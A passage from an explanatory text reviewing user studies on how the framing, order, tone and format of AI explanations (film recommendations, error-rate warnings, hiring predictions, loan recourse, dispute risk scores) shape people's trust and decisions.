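A one-sided explanation gives only the reasons in favour, unlike a positively framed chart. A two-sided explanation also gives the reasons against. People sometimes prefer one-sided explanations.

In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people explanations for eight film recommendations. Four explanations gave three good points about a film, and the other four gave two good points and then a mild drawback, such as "it contains some graphic violence". The researchers asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 5, judging its style and clarity rather than the film.

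| Measure | Good points only | Good points and a drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Effectiveness | 3.44 | 3.18 |

All four differences were statistically significant, with small to medium effects. But the drawback always came last, after the word "however", and several participants said that ending on a negative left a strong impression. The films were also well known, so people may have been rating their memories of them.

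Ahmad and colleagues suggest one-sided explanations only for low-stakes entertainment, where someone who picks a bad film can switch it off. They expect people to want more balance in areas such as health. The earlier research they review had mixed results. Two-sided explanations were well received for hotels, where a bad choice costs more, but made no significant difference for restaurants.

These ratings don't show that participants understood the recommendations. Transparency was measured by agreement with the statement "I understand why the item is recommended." The researchers drafted the explanations with ChatGPT and edited them by hand. In each one, they told participants that the film's features matched films they had watched before, without knowing what they had watched. Transparency still got the highest ratings of the four, even though there was no real reason for the recommendation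 that participants could have understood.

The ratings don't show that people made better decisions. One participant complained that when an explanation ended on a negative, "instantly I check out and don't really want to watch it". But if a viewer dislikes violence, an explanation that puts them off a violent film has helped them choose. To find out which kind of explanation helps people choose, researchers would have to let them watch the films and ask afterwards whether they were glad they did.

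One-sided reasons are riskier when the recommendation may be wrong. In the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, people followed the model more often when they saw its argument for its own answer. Marusich and colleagues report that much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong.

### Does the frame change what people do?

Several research groups have tested whether framing affects decisions as well as opinions. They framed an AI's accuracy or its overall prediction, not the contributions of individual features, so their results apply only indirectly to charts like the loan applicant's.

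In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease. An AI helped them, but it was always wrong about one kind of sample. Some students first read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The students later classified more samples without the AI.

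| What students read | Errors on the misleading samples, with the AI | Errors on the same kind of sample, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The difference between the two frames was not statistically significant, although it looks like a framing effect and the paper's abstract presents it as one. The clearest difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the misleading samples that students classified with the AI. Telling people how often the AI fails therefore seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show which wording is better. Students who read "80% correct" even gave a higher estimate of the AI's error rate (35%) than students who read "20% wrong" (27%), when the true rate was 17%.

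A larger experiment on hiring also found no effect of framing. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, had 749 people decide which job candidates to interview. They saw each candidate's education and work experience along with a model's prediction. One group saw the prediction as a probability of success (e.g. "80% probability of success"), another saw it as a probability of failure ("20% probability of failure"), and a third saw both figures in a table. The first two groups agreed with the model about as often as the third, with differences of no more than two percentage points.

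About half of the participants failed at least one attention check, but the result was the same among those who passed both. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other facts about the candidates drew attention away from the wording, much as tasting the beef weakened the effect of its label.

Agreement with the model is also a poor measure of this kind of distortion. Participants agreed with the model if they invited candidates whose predicted chance of success was at least 50% and turned down the others. If positive wording made recruiters keener on everyone, they would agree with the model more often about strong candidates and less often about weak ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Counting invitations would show whether this had happened.

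Framing may influence what people think of an AI more than what they do with it. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The more accurate a system was, the less it revealed about how it worked. Some participants saw accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and others saw error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. Those who saw accuracy rates trusted their chosen system slightly more and thought it more competent, by just under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But the wording had no significant effect on which system participants chose.

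Other results are mixed. Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, tested how 592 people responded to descriptions of an AI for choosing electricity tariffs. Positive descriptions of its ability to learn increased trust, but positive descriptions of its autonomy made people rely on it less. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), 51 gig drivers used a tool that recommended work schedules, and the effects on trust and reliance depended on how the tool presented its uncertainty.

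Reviewers disagree about what a 2020 experiment by Kim and Song found. Hunsicker and colleagues write that people accepted more advice from an AI with "80% accuracy" than from one with a "20% error rate". Vicente and Matute write that Kim and Song found no difference between the two frames. The reviewers agree that people accepted the most advice when they got no figure.

### What a refused applicant needs

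Positive framing can sound odd in a letter of refusal. "Your chance of approval is 38%" suggests that the application is still open, when the bank has already refused it. A clearer letter would say, "We refused your application. The model gave it a score of 38, and approval requires 50." It could then show how much each feature counted for or against approval.

The applicant needs to see the reasons for the refusal, both to understand it and to check that the bank's facts are correct. Many applicants will also want to know what they could change. Feature contributions don't show this, because they only compare the applicant with the average.

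Counterfactual explanations describe changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested several versions on 252 people who played refused loan applicants. They presented the study, *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

Half of the versions gave an exact value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The others gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model would approve any application with every feature inside its range. Each kind came as a table, sentences or number lines. Participants answered 12 questions, such as which change would get a loan approved, or which value could change least before the bank refused again.

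People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw exact values. Those who saw ranges also rated their understanding higher, and in this study people who rated it higher tended to score better. The format (table, sentences or number lines) made no significant difference to understanding, though people who saw number lines finished about two minutes sooner than people who saw sentences.

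Ranges did better partly because they contain more information. A single approved income doesn't show how far the income could fall before the bank refused the application, which people needed to know to answer some of the questions. Many people who saw exact values assumed that an application close to those values would pass. This natural guess can be wrong, and a real applicant might spend months saving because of it.

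Participants still wanted reasons. When asked how clear the explanations were, 69 of the 252 said they were confused about why the model required those particular values. Some of the advice was strange, such as borrowing more to get approved, and a few people suspected the lender was "predatory". The study had no group that saw feature contributions or plain reasons, so it can't show whether counterfactuals work better than either.

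An explanation that describes only how to get approved can also leave out reasons that the applicant can't change. If the applicant's postcode lowered their score, the bank could advise them to borrow less without mentioning the postcode. The advice might work, but the applicant wouldn't learn that they might have grounds for complaint. Showing the reasons before the ranges would avoid this.

### When there is no agreed good outcome

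Positive framing relies on the reader wanting a particular outcome, and readers of risk scores often don't. A family may want a low child welfare risk score, but a screener wants an accurate one, because a low score is harmful if the child is in danger. If the tool treated low risk as the positive outcome, every plus sign would mark a reason to leave the family alone.

A similar problem arises in medicine. Vicente and Matute cite research in which physicians chose surgery more often when they saw survival rates than when they saw death rates. Everyone wants patients to survive, but a tool that shows only survival rates might still lead doctors to choose surgery for patients who would be better off without it.

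In a dispute, evidence that helps one side hurts the other. Suppose a model predicts how an adjudicator will decide a quarrel over a rental deposit (the numbers are invented). The average tenant has a 50% chance of winning. Photographs from the day this tenant moved in add 18 percentage points, and a missed rent payment subtracts 8, so the model predicts a 60% chance that this tenant will win.

| Reason | Favours the tenant | Favours the landlord |
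|---|---|---|
| Photographs from moving day | 18 points | |
| Missed rent payment | | 8 points |

The columns replace the plus and minus signs, so the tenant, the landlord and a mediator can all use the same table. Neutral colours would also help, since red and green would again suggest that a win for one side is the good outcome.

Another approach is "evaluative AI", which Tim Miller proposed in 2023. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that such a system gives the evidence for and against every possible outcome without recommending one. With only two outcomes, the system repeats much of the evidence, because a reason for the tenant is also a reason against the landlord. The approach is more useful when a bank can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff, because evidence against approval may support either refusal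 or referral.

If hiring software reports one candidate's chance of success and another's chance of failure, a recruiter might prefer the first even when both are equally likely to succeed. Sánchez Olszewski recommends using the same frame for all candidates or showing both frames.

### Is framing harmless if every contribution stays visible?

There is a good argument that positive framing is legitimate. Reversing the signs removes no information, and a reader who wants the chance of rejection can subtract the chance of approval from 100%. A chart about rejection has a frame too, so avoiding positive framing wouldn't make the explanation neutral. If people often misread plus as good, the approval chart could give them a more accurate picture of the decision. The hiring experiment offers some support, since people who had other facts agreed with the model about as often in either frame.

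But people who saw the beef labels had full information too. They could have worked out that 75% lean beef is 25% fat, yet the wording still changed their ratings. Full disclosure lets people correct for a frame, but only if they notice it.

Other parts of the design can also influence people's judgement. In the film study, participants said that the drawback stood out because it came last. The child welfare researchers had also worried about order. Colour can matter too, since red and blue bars can suggest danger or safety whatever the numbers mean. A bank could influence a judgement while keeping every figure correct, for example by listing an applicant's income first in bold green and the debt last in pale grey.

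The tone of an explanation can matter even when people know where the advice comes from. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) compared neutral AI explanations with versions in other tones, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. Tone affected people's opinions on controversial topics whatever their age or personality, but it affected only some groups when they rated films or predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Overall, tone influenced older people more.

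It is still unknown how much framing affects decisions based on feature contributions, because none of these experiments compared people's decisions when the same contributions were framed in two ways. Researchers could show loan officers the same applications with either approval charts or rejection charts, then count approvals separately for applicants who later repaid and those who did not. If officers approved more applicants in both groups when they saw approval charts, the framing would be making them more generous without making them better at identifying who would repay.
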